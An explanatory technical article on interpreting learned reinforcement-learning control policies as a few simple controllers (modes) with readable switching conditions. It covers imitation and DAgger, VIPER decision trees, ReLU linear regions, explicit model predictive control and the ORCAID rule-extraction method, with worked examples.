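# Explaining learned control policies with interpretable modes and switching rules

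## Learned policies and the idea of explaining them by modes

A control policy is a rule that picks an action based on the current state of a system. Thermostats and autopilots use such rules, and for most of the history of control engineering, people wrote them by hand. In reinforcement learning, a computer instead finds the policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical score, and the result is usually a neural network with thousands of weights. The network may balance, steer or walk very well, but nobody can tell from the weights what it will do next or in which states it would act differently.

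One way to explain such a policy is to describe it as a few simple controllers, called modes, with readable conditions that determine when each one acts. For example, a driver might explain braking by saying that they coast when the gap to the car ahead is large, brake gently as it closes, and brake hard below some distance. Researchers hope to describe learned policies just as briefly while remaining accurate.

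### State, action, return and critic

The cart-pole is the usual teaching example. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top of it, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart sideways. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe the state s by four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The action a is one number, the sideways force. A policy π is then a function that takes four numbers and returns one, a = π(s). (A stochastic policy returns a probability for each possible action instead.)

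After every action, the system moves to a new state and the learner receives a reward, such as one point for each step the pole stays up. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and the learner is trained to make it large. Many definitions multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

A critic is a learned estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows when the system takes action a in state s and the policy acts from then on. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the exact quantity recursively. For a deterministic policy their definition comes to

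Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, π(s′))],

where R is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and E the average over the states that might come next. With the pole upright and still, a small push to the left and a small push to the right have nearly the same Q. With the pole well over to one side, a push the wrong way drops it and forfeits all later reward, so the Q values lie far apart. The size of that gap measures how much the choice of action matters in a given state.

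### Why a neural policy is hard to read and to check

Each weight in a neural policy contributes to the action in many states, and changing one weight changes the behaviour in all of them, so no single part of the network encodes the rule for a particular situation, such as a tilted pole.

Checking is hard for the same reason. Bastani and colleagues timed it for a neural policy and a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state ("is the angle above 0.02?") ending in a leaf that gives the action. On a version of the video game Pong with seven state variables, they computed how far the state can move before the policy's action changes. A tree with 769 nodes took under 3 seconds per state. For the neural policy, they used Reluplex, a verification tool for networks, and asked for much less precision than for the tree. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and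 timed out after an hour on the fifth. The tree was modeled on a different network, so the figures compare two kinds of policy rather than two versions of the same policy. Reluplex also dates from 2017, so the absolute times are a poor guide to how long newer tools would take.

The same authors report a more encouraging result for the cart-pole. A decision tree with one test and two leaves, push left and push right, earned the full return of 200, as the neural policy had, so the network was far more complicated than the task required.

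### A few simple controllers and a rule for choosing among them

Written out, the idea is

π(s) ≈ π_k(s), where k = g(s).

The function g takes the state and returns a mode number k, and π_k is the simple controller used in that mode. The explanation is better when there are fewer controllers, each one is simpler, and g is easier for a person to read. A common choice for π_k is a linear (strictly, affine) controller, a = w·s + b, which multiplies each state variable by a fixed weight, sums the results, and adds a constant. Each weight is easy to interpret. For example, the weight on tilt is the force added per degree of tilt.

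Engineers have long experience with controllers of about this complexity. The textbook chapter *PID Control* (2020) cites a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. PID is a feedback rule with terms for the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

There is some evidence that many neural policies divide up this way. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) examined policies that could choose any force within a range and found that, in several simulated tasks, they converged on the two extremes. In a cart-pole task where the controller had to swing the pole up before balancing it, the behaviour split into two phases, with full pushes during the swing and almost no force during balancing. A penalty on large actions made the extremes less common, so the modes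 depend on the reward as well as the physics.

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) reduces a neural policy for the Mountain Car problem to two rules of the form "condition ⇒ linear controller". In this problem, a car at the bottom of a valley has to build up enough energy to climb out, and the state is its position x and velocity v. When any of three conditions holds, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4; otherwise it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. The two rules performed as well as the network. Because the method scales x and v to run from 0 to 1, the first expression is always positive and the second is always negative. The policy therefore accelerates the car in one direction when any of the conditions holds and in the other direction otherwise.

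ORCAID's rules are a surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to an existing policy to explain it without changing it. The alternative is a policy that is interpretable by design. Such a policy has a readable form from the start of training, so it needs no separate model to explain it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts 34 works that fit surrogates, half of them using decision trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy directly. The count of 54 is generous because it includes a number of works, mostly on hierarchical policies and trees, that aim for performance rather than interpretability.

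*Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) favours training the readable policy directly over copying another policy, because a copy's errors grow with the length of the task, whereas direct training can still find the best policy in the readable family. But readable models can be hard to train. When Bastani and colleagues tried an older method of growing a tree policy directly, it reached a return of only 104.3 out of 200 on the cart-pole after 200,000 runs.

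The two uses can also overlap. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees so that they could verify a tree and then use it as the controller. A tree used this way is a policy, and people should judge it as one. It explains the network only if the network is still the controller.

### Imitation, and why the copy drifts

The obvious way to build a surrogate is imitation. One runs the original policy (the teacher), records state-action pairs (s, π(s)), and fits a simpler model to them. For a linear controller, this means choosing w and b to minimize the average of (w·s + b − π(s))², usually plus a mild penalty on large weights.

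The difficulty starts when the copy runs in closed loop, meaning that each action changes the next state. The training pairs cover only states the teacher visits. Suppose a copy of a good cart-pole policy pushes slightly too weakly, so the pole leans further than it ever did in the recordings. The copy was not trained on such angles, so its next push is worse and the pole leans further still.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the copy errs with probability ε per step on the teacher's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because a mistake can come at any step and may spoil all the steps after it. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, that allows 40 mistakes, whereas multiplying T by ε would suggest 0.2. The bound is tight, because in some problems the number of extra mistakes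 does grow with the square of T.

Continuous actions can make matters much worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic copy can have an error in operation that exceeds its error on the teacher's states by a factor exponential in T, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. The result concerns learning from recordings alone, and it has exceptions, such as when the recordings spread widely enough over the state space. Copies with jumps, which switching rules can produce, can also escape it, but only if the system itself is stable. For unstable systems, such as a pole standing on its end, the paper shows that changing the form of the copy gives no general protection. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*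 (2025) accordingly separates "on-expert error" from "trajectory error", since a surrogate with a small on-expert error may still have a large trajectory error.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, repairs the drift by collecting data where the copy actually goes:

1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit a copy.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
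3. Label each of those states with the action that the original policy would take there.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, refit the copy on all of them, and go back to step 2.

The method returns the copy that did best in validation. Step 3 is awkward for a human teacher, who has to supply the right action for situations they would never have got into. When the teacher is a network, each label takes one evaluation, so the method suits surrogates particularly well.

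Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game by training a linear controller to imitate a human driver. Plain imitation did not improve with more data, because the driver's laps were much alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

DAgger cannot make up for a model family that is too small to represent the teacher. Its guarantee is roughly that the copy's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any model in the chosen family achieves on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher needs three modes and the family allows only two, the resulting error remains in ε_N however many rounds of data are collected.

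The value of u can be as large as T when a single mistake is fatal, and the critic helps in such cases. VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' version of DAgger, uses the critic to sample each training state in proportion to the gap between the value of the teacher's action there and that of the worst action. The tree then fits best where errors do the most harm. To reach a perfect score on Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967.

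### A small policy with three modes

Nearly every real controller contains a simple kind of switching, because motors and valves have limits. Johansson, in lectures on control at KTH in Stockholm, writes the limit as a function with three cases: the minimum, the maximum, and the requested value when it lies in between. That is enough for a complete example. Let an object sit on a rail at position x between −1 and 1, with its target at 0, and let a positive action push it to the right. The policy is

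a = clip(−2x, −1, 1),

where clip leaves −2x alone if it lies between −1 and 1 and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit.

A neural network with two hidden units computes the same function. The units are ReLUs, the commonest kind, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero: relu(z) = max(z, 0). The network is

a = 1 − relu(2x + 1) + relu(2x − 1).

| Position | relu(2x + 1) | relu(2x − 1) | Action | Mode |
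|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | full push to the right |
| −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 2x + 1 | 0 | −2x | proportional correction |
| x > 0.5 | 2x + 1 | 2x − 1 | −1 | full push to the left |

Process engineers call the middle stretch the proportional band, and course notes from the University of South Australia attribute it to this same limit on the actuator. The three modes describe the network exactly, which no two linear controllers could do. Whether the object comes to rest at 0 depends on how it moves, which the formula does not specify.

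In principle, the same reading works for any network of ReLU units with a linear output, since each pattern of active and inactive units reduces the network to a linear formula. But one hidden layer of 64 units over the four cart-pole variables can divide the state space into as many as 679,121 regions, and an exact list of that length is too long to be a useful explanation. For networks of practical size, an explanation by modes therefore usually has to merge regions and accept some error.

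### What a good explanation has to supply

The number of modes has to be small enough for a person to work through. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace which tests in a VIPER tree led to an action, but that no human could carry out the computation of a deep tree themselves. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that scored nearly as well as the network (4,014 against 4,189), but its 9,757 nodes make it close to useless as an explanation.

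The conditions have to be readable too. A short list of modes does not help if g is a neural network, or if each boundary is a weighted sum of too many variables to put into words. Simple controllers can be hard to read for the same reason. The linear controller that steered the kart had more than 1,400 weights, because its inputs were three colour values for each pixel of a 25-by-19 image.

Finally, the explanation has to be true of the original policy. This is automatic for a policy that is interpretable by design, since the readable rules are what runs, but not for a surrogate. An earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), grants that surrogates can reach reasonable performance and fidelity (agreement with the original's actions) but points out that they still explain the approximation rather than the original policy.

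Bastani and colleagues built a 31-node tree that played a toy version of Pong perfectly in every test run. But using a formal check, they found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not have that fault, but they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

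## What counts as a mode and what counts as a switching condition

A mode is one simple controller together with the situations in which it acts. Making that exact takes three choices: a set S of states to describe, a class of controllers that count as simple (the affine ones, say), and a tolerance ε. A description of a policy π by K modes then consists of controllers π_1, …, π_K from that class and a rule g that assigns each state a number from 1 to K, such that

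|π(s) − π_k(s)| ≤ ε, where k = g(s), for every s in S.

Mode k is the controller π_k plus its region, the set of states where g(s) = k. The rule g is the switching condition. If ε is 0, the description is exact. Most surrogates meet a weaker standard, because fitting usually minimizes average error and may leave a large error in a few states.

The number of modes a policy has depends on these choices. The policy a = clip(−2x, −1, 1), which pushes an object on a rail towards its target at x = 0, has three affine modes. If only constant actions count as simple, no finite number of modes reproduces the policy exactly, but four reproduce it to within 0.25. The complexity of the rule g must also be limited, since any policy that only ever pushes fully left or fully right has two constant modes, however complicated the boundary between them.

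### Clusters, physical modes and skills

The states in a mode share the formula that turns the state into the action, but they need not resemble one another. On the rail, x = −0.4 and x = 0.4 are far apart but both follow the rule a = −2x. The states x = 0.49 and x = 0.51 belong to different modes even though they are almost the same, so clustering similar states is not enough to find the modes. Grouping states by action doesn't work either, because the middle mode contains every action from −1 to 1.

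A physical mode, unlike a controller mode, is a set of states in which one law of motion holds. A walking robot moves by one law while its foot is on the ground and by another while the foot is in the air. *Hierarchical Decomposition of Nonlinear Dynamics and Control for System Identification* (Abdulsamad and Peters, 2020) uses a bouncing ball as its simplest example, which has two physical modes and no controller. The rail policy, by contrast, has three controller modes that do not depend on any change in the physics.

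Some methods assume that the two kinds of mode coincide. Abdulsamad and Peters fit one hidden number z per time step, which selects both a linear law of motion and a linear controller. They applied the method to two neural policies, one with 4,545 parameters that swings up and balances a pendulum and one with 17,537 parameters that does the same for a cart-pole. The resulting controllers had five modes each and succeeded in over 95% of attempts. A swinging pendulum does not hit anything, so its five modes are pieces of an approximation to smooth motion rather than physical events. Because z selects both the law of motion and the controller, a change in z may mean that either or both changed.

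A skill (an "option" in reinforcement learning), such as opening a door, is a sub-policy that typically runs for many steps, with one condition for starting and another for stopping. The sub-policy is often a neural network, so naming the skill does not explain how the action depends on the state. Explaining that may take several modes. In the rail example, even "bring the object to the centre" uses two modes, a full push followed by a proportional correction. A mode has no minimum duration, because the switching condition applies to the current state at every step.

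### Linear regions of a ReLU network

The closest relative of a mode is a linear region of a ReLU network. In any given state, each unit is either on (its input is positive) or off, and the list of which units are on is the activation pattern. For each layer, let D be a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for every unit that is on and zeros elsewhere. A network with two hidden layers is then

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

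As long as the pattern stays the same, D₁ and D₂ are constant, and the expression reduces to a single affine map Ax + c with A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Each unit also contributes one linear inequality, depending on whether its input is positive, and together these inequalities bound the flat-sided region where the pattern holds. A ReLU policy with a linear output is therefore exactly piecewise affine.

Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and three layers of two units:

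- u₁ = relu(x₂ − x₁) and u₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 4)
- u₃ = relu(4 − u₁ − 3u₂) and u₄ = relu(4 − 3u₁ − u₂)
- u₅ = relu(u₃ + 3u₄ − 4) and u₆ = relu(3u₃ + u₄ − 4)

At the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, every unit except u₂ is on. Substituting from the top down gives u₅ = 12 − 10(x₂ − x₁) and u₆ = 12 − 6(x₂ − x₁). These formulas hold wherever x₂ − x₁ lies between 0 and 1.2 and x₁ + x₂ is at most 4. The other inequalities follow from these.

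Six units have 64 possible patterns, but only 20 of them occur in this network, because many combinations contradict each other. Serra and colleagues prove a general upper bound. For n₀ inputs and L hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L units, the number of regions is at most

Σ C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. The sum runs over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L in which each j_l is at least 0 and at most the smallest of n₀, n_l, and the differences n_i − j_i for all earlier layers i. For the six-unit network, the bound comes to 30. For a cart-pole policy with one hidden layer of 64 units, adding a second such layer raises the bound from 679,121 to about 461 billion.

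These are maxima, which don't depend on what a particular policy has learned. Serra and Ramalingam (2018) point out in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* that the known formulas give the same bound for all networks with the same dimensions, and that listing the regions of a given network is prohibitively slow.

A more informative approach is to count the regions that a policy passes through. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) did this for four simulated robots, using 18 network shapes with 32 to 192 hidden units. It counted the region boundaries that each robot crossed on its path through the state space. The count was roughly proportional to the number of units. Training raised it by only about 50% along the path of the finished policy, and paths made of random actions crossed about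 as many boundaries per unit of length. If the regions corresponded to the parts of a gait, their number should depend on the gait and not on the size of the network.

Cohan and colleagues also trained networks of the same shapes to imitate the finished half-cheetah policies. The copies earned similar returns but crossed far fewer region boundaries. Part of the difference may come from the copies' different starting weights, which is a reason not to read the regions as a description of behaviour.

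A region can be meaningless. If we add two units that both compute relu(x) to the rail policy's network, with output weights of 1 and −1, they always cancel and the policy is unchanged, but a new boundary at x = 0 cuts the middle mode in two. Serra and colleagues note that the literature has two definitions of a linear region. One counts activation patterns, as we do here, and the other counts connected areas where the function is linear. The second definition would rejoin the two halves.

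Joining identical pieces is rarely enough, because neighbouring regions in a trained network usually have slightly different formulas. In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) observe that a network may have almost as many patterns as inputs, so they cluster the patterns into a few regimes. The exact decomposition doesn't provide an overview of the policy, but it is still useful for a single state, where the matrix A gives the precise response to a small change.

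### Control problems whose solution has exact modes

In one family of model predictive control problems, the optimal controller consists of affine modes with a clear meaning. At each step, a model predictive controller uses a model to predict the next N steps, finds the sequence of actions with the lowest cost, applies the first action, and repeats the process from the new state. Suppose the model is linear, the cost is a sum of squared deviations and squared actions, and the limits on states and actions are linear inequalities. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) shows that the optimal action is then a continuous, piecewise affine function of the current state. Engineers can compute this function in advance, which is why the approach is called explicit model predictive control.

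Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, write the result as

a = K_i s + g_i whenever Z_i s ≤ z_i,

with one gain K_i, one constant g_i and one list of inequalities for each region i. The regions come from the limits. In any given state, some limits bind (the best plan runs right up against them) and the others make no difference. Once it is settled which limits bind, one can treat those as equations and drop the rest, and the minimum of a quadratic cost under linear equations is an affine function of the starting state.

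The rail policy is an example with N = 1. Suppose a push a moves the object from x to x + a/4, and the cost is (x + a/4)² + a²/16. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = −2x. If the motor's limits are −1 and 1, the best action is −2x when that is within the limits and the nearer limit otherwise. The three modes correspond to the upper limit binding, neither limit binding, and the lower limit binding. A reader can therefore see where each mode begins and why. *The explicit solution of constrained LP-based receding horizon control* (Bemporad, 2000) makes this point about a related method based on linear programming, whose explicit solution "gives insight on the action of the controller in different regions".

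Exact modes can be too numerous to read. According to Karg and Lucia, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon N and with the number of constraints. Some regions share a control law, and only the first action of each plan is applied, so regions whose plans differ only at later steps can count as one mode. Merging them shortens the list of modes but doesn't stop it from growing. Karg and Lucia replace the controller with a neural network, which needs less memory. They prove that ReLU networks of a suitable size can represent any such controller exactly, and *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) recommends the same substitution. So engineers sometimes turn a controller with known modes into a network, which is the reverse of explaining a network by finding its modes.

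### Hard, soft and history-dependent switching

In hard switching, exactly one controller acts at a time. In soft switching, the action is a weighted average,

π(s) = w₁(s)π₁(s) + … + w_K(s)π_K(s),

with weights that depend on the state, are never negative and add up to 1. Hard switching is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Some models instead treat the weights as probabilities and draw one controller at random, which is still hard switching at each step. The difference matters when controllers disagree. If one steers left around an obstacle, the other steers right, and the weights are equal, the average goes straight into the obstacle, while a random draw goes around it.

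Soft switching can also produce behaviour that none of the controllers produces alone. For example, suppose two controllers for the rail ignore the position x, with one always outputting a = 1 and the other a = −1. If the first has weight 1/(1 + e^(4x)) and the second has the remainder, their weighted average is a = −tanh(2x), which levels off smoothly towards 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Near the target, this is close to the proportional correction a = −2x. A reader couldn't see this from the two controllers alone, because the correction comes entirely from the weights.

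A smoothly blended policy like this one has no natural number of modes. Between x = −1 and x = 1, a single linear controller stays within 0.2 of it and three affine ones can stay within 0.04, and the number needed keeps rising as the tolerance shrinks further. The clipped policy needs three modes however small the tolerance is. A useful check when fitting a few hard modes to a policy is whether the boundaries stay in place as the tolerance changes. If they move, they are a convenient way to divide up a curve and don't mark any special change in the policy.

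Switching conditions also differ in what they depend on. The simplest use only the current state, k_t = g(s_t). Others also use the previous mode, k_t = g(s_t, k_{t−1}). A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 needs the second kind. At 20 degrees, the heating stays as it was, so the temperature alone does not determine the action. People usually write such conditions as state machines, which list the allowed changes between modes.

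A surrogate with this kind of memory can give two different actions in the same state. If the original policy is a function of the state alone, at least one of those actions must be wrong. The memory may still be worth having if it makes the rule much shorter, but it is not a feature of the original policy. But if the original policy has memory, or if the recorded state leaves out something the policy could sense, the previous mode may carry information that the explanation needs.

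Abdulsamad and Peters let the probability of the next mode depend on the previous mode, the state and the action. They compared this model with an older kind in which the next mode depends only on the previous one. The newer model predicted the motion of a bouncing ball better, as one would expect, since the ball's height determines when it bounces. But its switching condition was harder to read. The condition was a small neural network with 16 hidden units, and the general form of the model has a separate set of weights for each ordered pair of modes, or 25 sets for five modes.

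### Policies that prepare for a change in the dynamics

A good policy sometimes has to respond to a change before it happens, as when a driver sees ice ahead and brakes while the road is still dry. *SAC-MoE* (D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) uses such cases to argue that switching policies are inadequate for systems whose dynamics change abruptly.

D'Souza and colleagues consider a switching policy with one controller for each physical mode, each trained in an environment where only that mode occurs. The active mode determines which controller acts. They even assume that the active mode is known at every step, which it would not be in a real vehicle. They object that each controller picks actions that will help later in the run only if the dynamics stay the same. At a boundary between modes, a different controller takes over with actions suited to a different course, and the earlier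 actions may never help.

They demonstrate this with a simulated vehicle whose heading and speed follow a standard model plus disturbances proportional to a number μ. One policy learned to drive with μ = 0 and another with μ = 6, and the test area contained patches with each value. Over 200 runs, switching between the two policies scored lower than using the μ = 0 policy everywhere. In the worst case, the vehicle got trapped at a boundary between patches while control passed back and forth between the policies.

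In a racing simulation with patches of low, medium and high friction, the switching policy crashed in every run. D'Souza and colleagues' alternative, a soft mixture of four neural experts trained together on mixed tracks, crashed in 40% of runs. On tracks with low friction throughout, the switching policy did better, crashing in 19% of runs compared with 81% for the mixture. So at least one of the separate controllers was good at its own task.

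However, D'Souza and colleagues also trained a single policy, without switching, on one surface at a time, and it too crashed in every run that combined all three surfaces. The racing failures may therefore come from never having practised the transitions rather than from switching. The vehicle with the two values of μ is better evidence against switching itself, because switching there worked less well than using one controller throughout.

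Neither experiment counts against explaining a policy by modes, because the argument concerns controllers trained in isolation and a switching condition tied to the boundaries of the physics. A surrogate instead copies a policy trained on the whole task, and its boundaries can go wherever the policy's actions change.

A controller can need more modes than its environment has. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second towards ice, where the safe speed is 10. Braking slows the car by 8 metres per second each second on asphalt but only 1 on ice, so reaching the safe speed takes 50 metres on asphalt and 400 on ice. A sensible policy for these two surfaces therefore has three modes: hold 30, brake, and hold 10. At speed v, it starts braking when the distance to the ice falls to (v² − 100)/16 metres, which is ordinary hard switching. An explanation with one mode per surface would have no mode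 for braking, so the braking would look like an error in the asphalt controller.

D'Souza and colleagues describe the gate of their mixture as interpretable because it activates similar experts at similar levels of friction and different experts at very different levels. This activation correlates with the physical modes but doesn't give a readable switching condition. The experts are also neural networks, and in the hardest, most slippery conditions the activity spreads over more of them, which makes it harder to identify a dominant expert.

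The braking rule also requires the state to include the distance to the ice. In the racing simulation, none of the policies received the friction ahead. Some received the friction at the car's current position, but the mixture did not. The mixture therefore could not brake for a particular patch before reaching it, and could prepare only by driving cautiously everywhere. D'Souza and colleagues acknowledge that their policy is more conservative than it would need to be with better information. This caution lowers the speed in every mode and does not form a separate mode, so a faithful list of modes would include the lower speeds but not the reason for them.

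## Decision trees with a simple controller at each leaf

A decision tree is the most direct way to write down modes with hard switching. Each internal node tests the current state, and each path of answers ends at a leaf with a simple controller. Joining the tests on a path with "and" gives the switching condition for that leaf. The rail policy a = clip(−2x, −1, 1), which pushes an object towards x = 0, needs two tests and three leaves:

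- If x < −0.5, then a = 1.
- Otherwise, if x > 0.5, then a = −1.
- Otherwise, a = −2x.

Every state reaches exactly one leaf, so the conditions cannot overlap or leave gaps. If two leaves hold the same controller, they belong to one mode, whose condition joins the two paths with "or". A tree can therefore have more leaves than the policy has modes.

### Constant and linear leaves

The simplest leaf holds a constant action. This suits a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, such as push left or push right, but the tree can need many leaves when the action is continuous. On the rail, the policy's actions span a range of width 2, and a constant leaf with tolerance ε covers a range of width 2ε. The tree therefore needs 1/ε leaves, which is 20 for a tolerance of 0.05 and 100 for a tolerance of 0.01. With linear leaves, it needs three for any tolerance.

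However, a linear leaf takes longer to read, because it has a separate formula for each component of the action, and each formula has a weight for every state variable plus a constant. The half-cheetah has 17 state variables and six motors, so a single leaf can contain 6 × 18 = 108 numbers. Methods with linear leaves usually remove some of the weights for this reason.

### Single-variable and oblique splits

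Most trees test one variable at a time ("is the velocity above 0.3?"), so their boundaries run parallel to the axes. An oblique split instead compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold.

Suppose position x and velocity v both run from 0 to 1, and a policy pushes left when x + v > 1 and right otherwise. One oblique test reproduces the policy exactly, but a tree with single-variable tests has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. If the tree divides the square into 25 equal vertical strips and cuts each strip at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle, it has 50 leaves and still gives the wrong action on 1% of the square.

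No other tree with single-variable tests and 50 leaves can have a lower error. If a leaf contains a stretch of the diagonal with horizontal length l, its constant action is wrong on an area of at least l²/2. These lengths add up to 1, so the total error is smallest when they are equal, and with L leaves it is at least 1/(2L). Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many leaves, or about a hundred times as many if the sum has three variables.

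Some oblique splits are easier to read than others. In a pendulum model that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extracted with ORCAID, the first condition is 0.24y + 0.97ω ≥ 0.60, where y is a coordinate of the pendulum's tip and ω is its angular velocity, both scaled to the range 0 to 1. This is mostly a test of angular velocity, with a threshold that falls from 0.62 to 0.37 as y rises from 0 to 1.

Their split for Swimmer, a simulated robot that swims by bending two joints, is harder to interpret. It weights the angle of the second joint by 0.7, the speed of the tip along one axis by −0.6, and three other quantities by 0.2 each. They interpret the states above the threshold as those where the robot is folded and has little upward speed, possibly the stroke that produces thrust. This summary is plausible but leaves out three of the five terms.

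### VIPER

VIPER (2018), by Bastani and colleagues, is the usual starting point for extracting trees from neural policies. It follows the DAgger loop but draws its training states from the collected data with probability proportional to

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where Q is the original policy's critic and V(s) is the value of the action that the original policy takes in s. The weight is the most that a single wrong action could cost in that state. Suppose the two possible pushes on a cart-pole are worth 100 and 99 when the pole is upright, and 100 and 10 when it is leaning. The leaning state then has a weight of 90 and the upright state a weight of 1. VIPER fits the tree to the resampled data with CART, a standard algorithm that picks the best single-variable test at each node in turn.

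Bastani and colleagues use a constructed task of T steps to show why counting mistakes is not enough. One policy differs from the teacher on only about one step in T, but its return is zero because it gets the decisive step wrong. Another differs on a fixed share of the steps, yet its return is within a constant of the best possible return, T. Minimizing the number of differences selects the first policy, whereas weighting each difference by how much it lowers the return selects the second.

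The weighting also removes the factor u, the largest loss one mistake can cause, from DAgger's bound of uTε_N plus a constant. The training error ε_N now reflects how serious each mistake is, so serious mistakes raise the bound only if the copy makes them. However, the proof requires a kind of learner that does not exist for decision trees, so the guarantee motivates VIPER but does not apply to it.

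When a neural policy has no critic but assigns probabilities to its actions, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of Q. An action that the policy almost never takes then counts as a serious mistake.

In practice, VIPER's main advantage over DAgger was that it produced smaller trees. On Pong, its tree had about a tenth as many nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. A likely reason is that CART, which VIPER uses to build its trees, chooses one test at a time and never revisits a choice.

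Trees with a constant action at each leaf are still used when the controller chooses from a fixed list of actions. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to reroute power in a simulated grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. They then fitted a tree with 100 leaves to the network's behaviour in states where at least one line was near its limit. Over 100 test episodes, the tree had a mean reward of 5,584, compared with 4,530 for the network. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

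The tree is weaker as an explanation of the network. It chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but one leaf, which always gives the same action, covers 89.6% of the samples. If that share also holds for the test states, always choosing that action would match the network at least 68% of the time. The network also relied mainly on line loads, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished training and that the tree did better partly because it always takes the same action in the same state.

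### Linear Model U-Trees

*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) is an early example of linear formulas in the leaves, but the formulas predict the critic's values instead of the action. The method fits one tree per action, and the policy takes the action whose tree predicts the highest value. The leaves are therefore not modes in the sense used here. The action changes wherever the predictions of two trees cross, and no node in either tree tests for that condition.

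The trees were also large. After training on data from the finished network, the cart-pole trees had 416 leaves and a return of 148, compared with 176 for the network. The Mountain Car trees had 453 leaves and a return of −150, compared with −126.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with M5, an older algorithm for trees with linear leaves, using records from the network's whole training period. On Mountain Car, M5 used fewer leaves and predicted the critic's values with a lower average error (0.18 against 0.47), but its return was worse (−179 against −155). They attribute the worse return to the poor actions the network took early in training. M5 fitted all the records equally, whereas their method fitted the more recent ones more closely.

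### How ORCAID builds its rules

ORCAID combines oblique splits with linear leaves that predict the action directly. It was designed for continuous actions, and it works as follows:

1. Run the original policy, record the states it visits, and scale each variable to run from 0 to 1. Group the states into clusters, pick cluster centres at random, add a little noise to each, and ask the policy for its action at the resulting point. This stops the places that the policy visits most often from dominating the fit, and it adds states slightly off the usual path.
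2. Fit a single linear controller to all the data. If its error is small enough, stop. Otherwise, look for a hyperplane (a line when there are two variables) that divides the data in two.
3. To find the hyperplane, first simplify the state to a few combined variables. Draw as many sample points as there are variables left, compute the hyperplane through them, and repeat many times. Keep the best candidate and, if its error is still too large, refine it with an evolutionary search.
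4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until the fit is good enough, too few samples remain, or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
5. In each leaf, fit a linear controller by least squares for each component of the action. Remove any variable whose weight is close to zero or whose removal hardly increases the error.
6. Merge neighbouring leaves if one linear controller fits both nearly as well as two did, then simplify the combined conditions.

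The score for a candidate split with weights w and threshold b is

ℓ(w, b) = (N_L / N) · MSE_L + (N_R / N) · MSE_R.

Here N_L and N_R are the numbers of samples on the two sides, N is their total, and each MSE is the mean squared error of a linear controller fitted to that side's samples, averaged over the components of the action. A split scores well if the action is nearly linear on each side, rather than nearly constant as in a tree with constant leaves.

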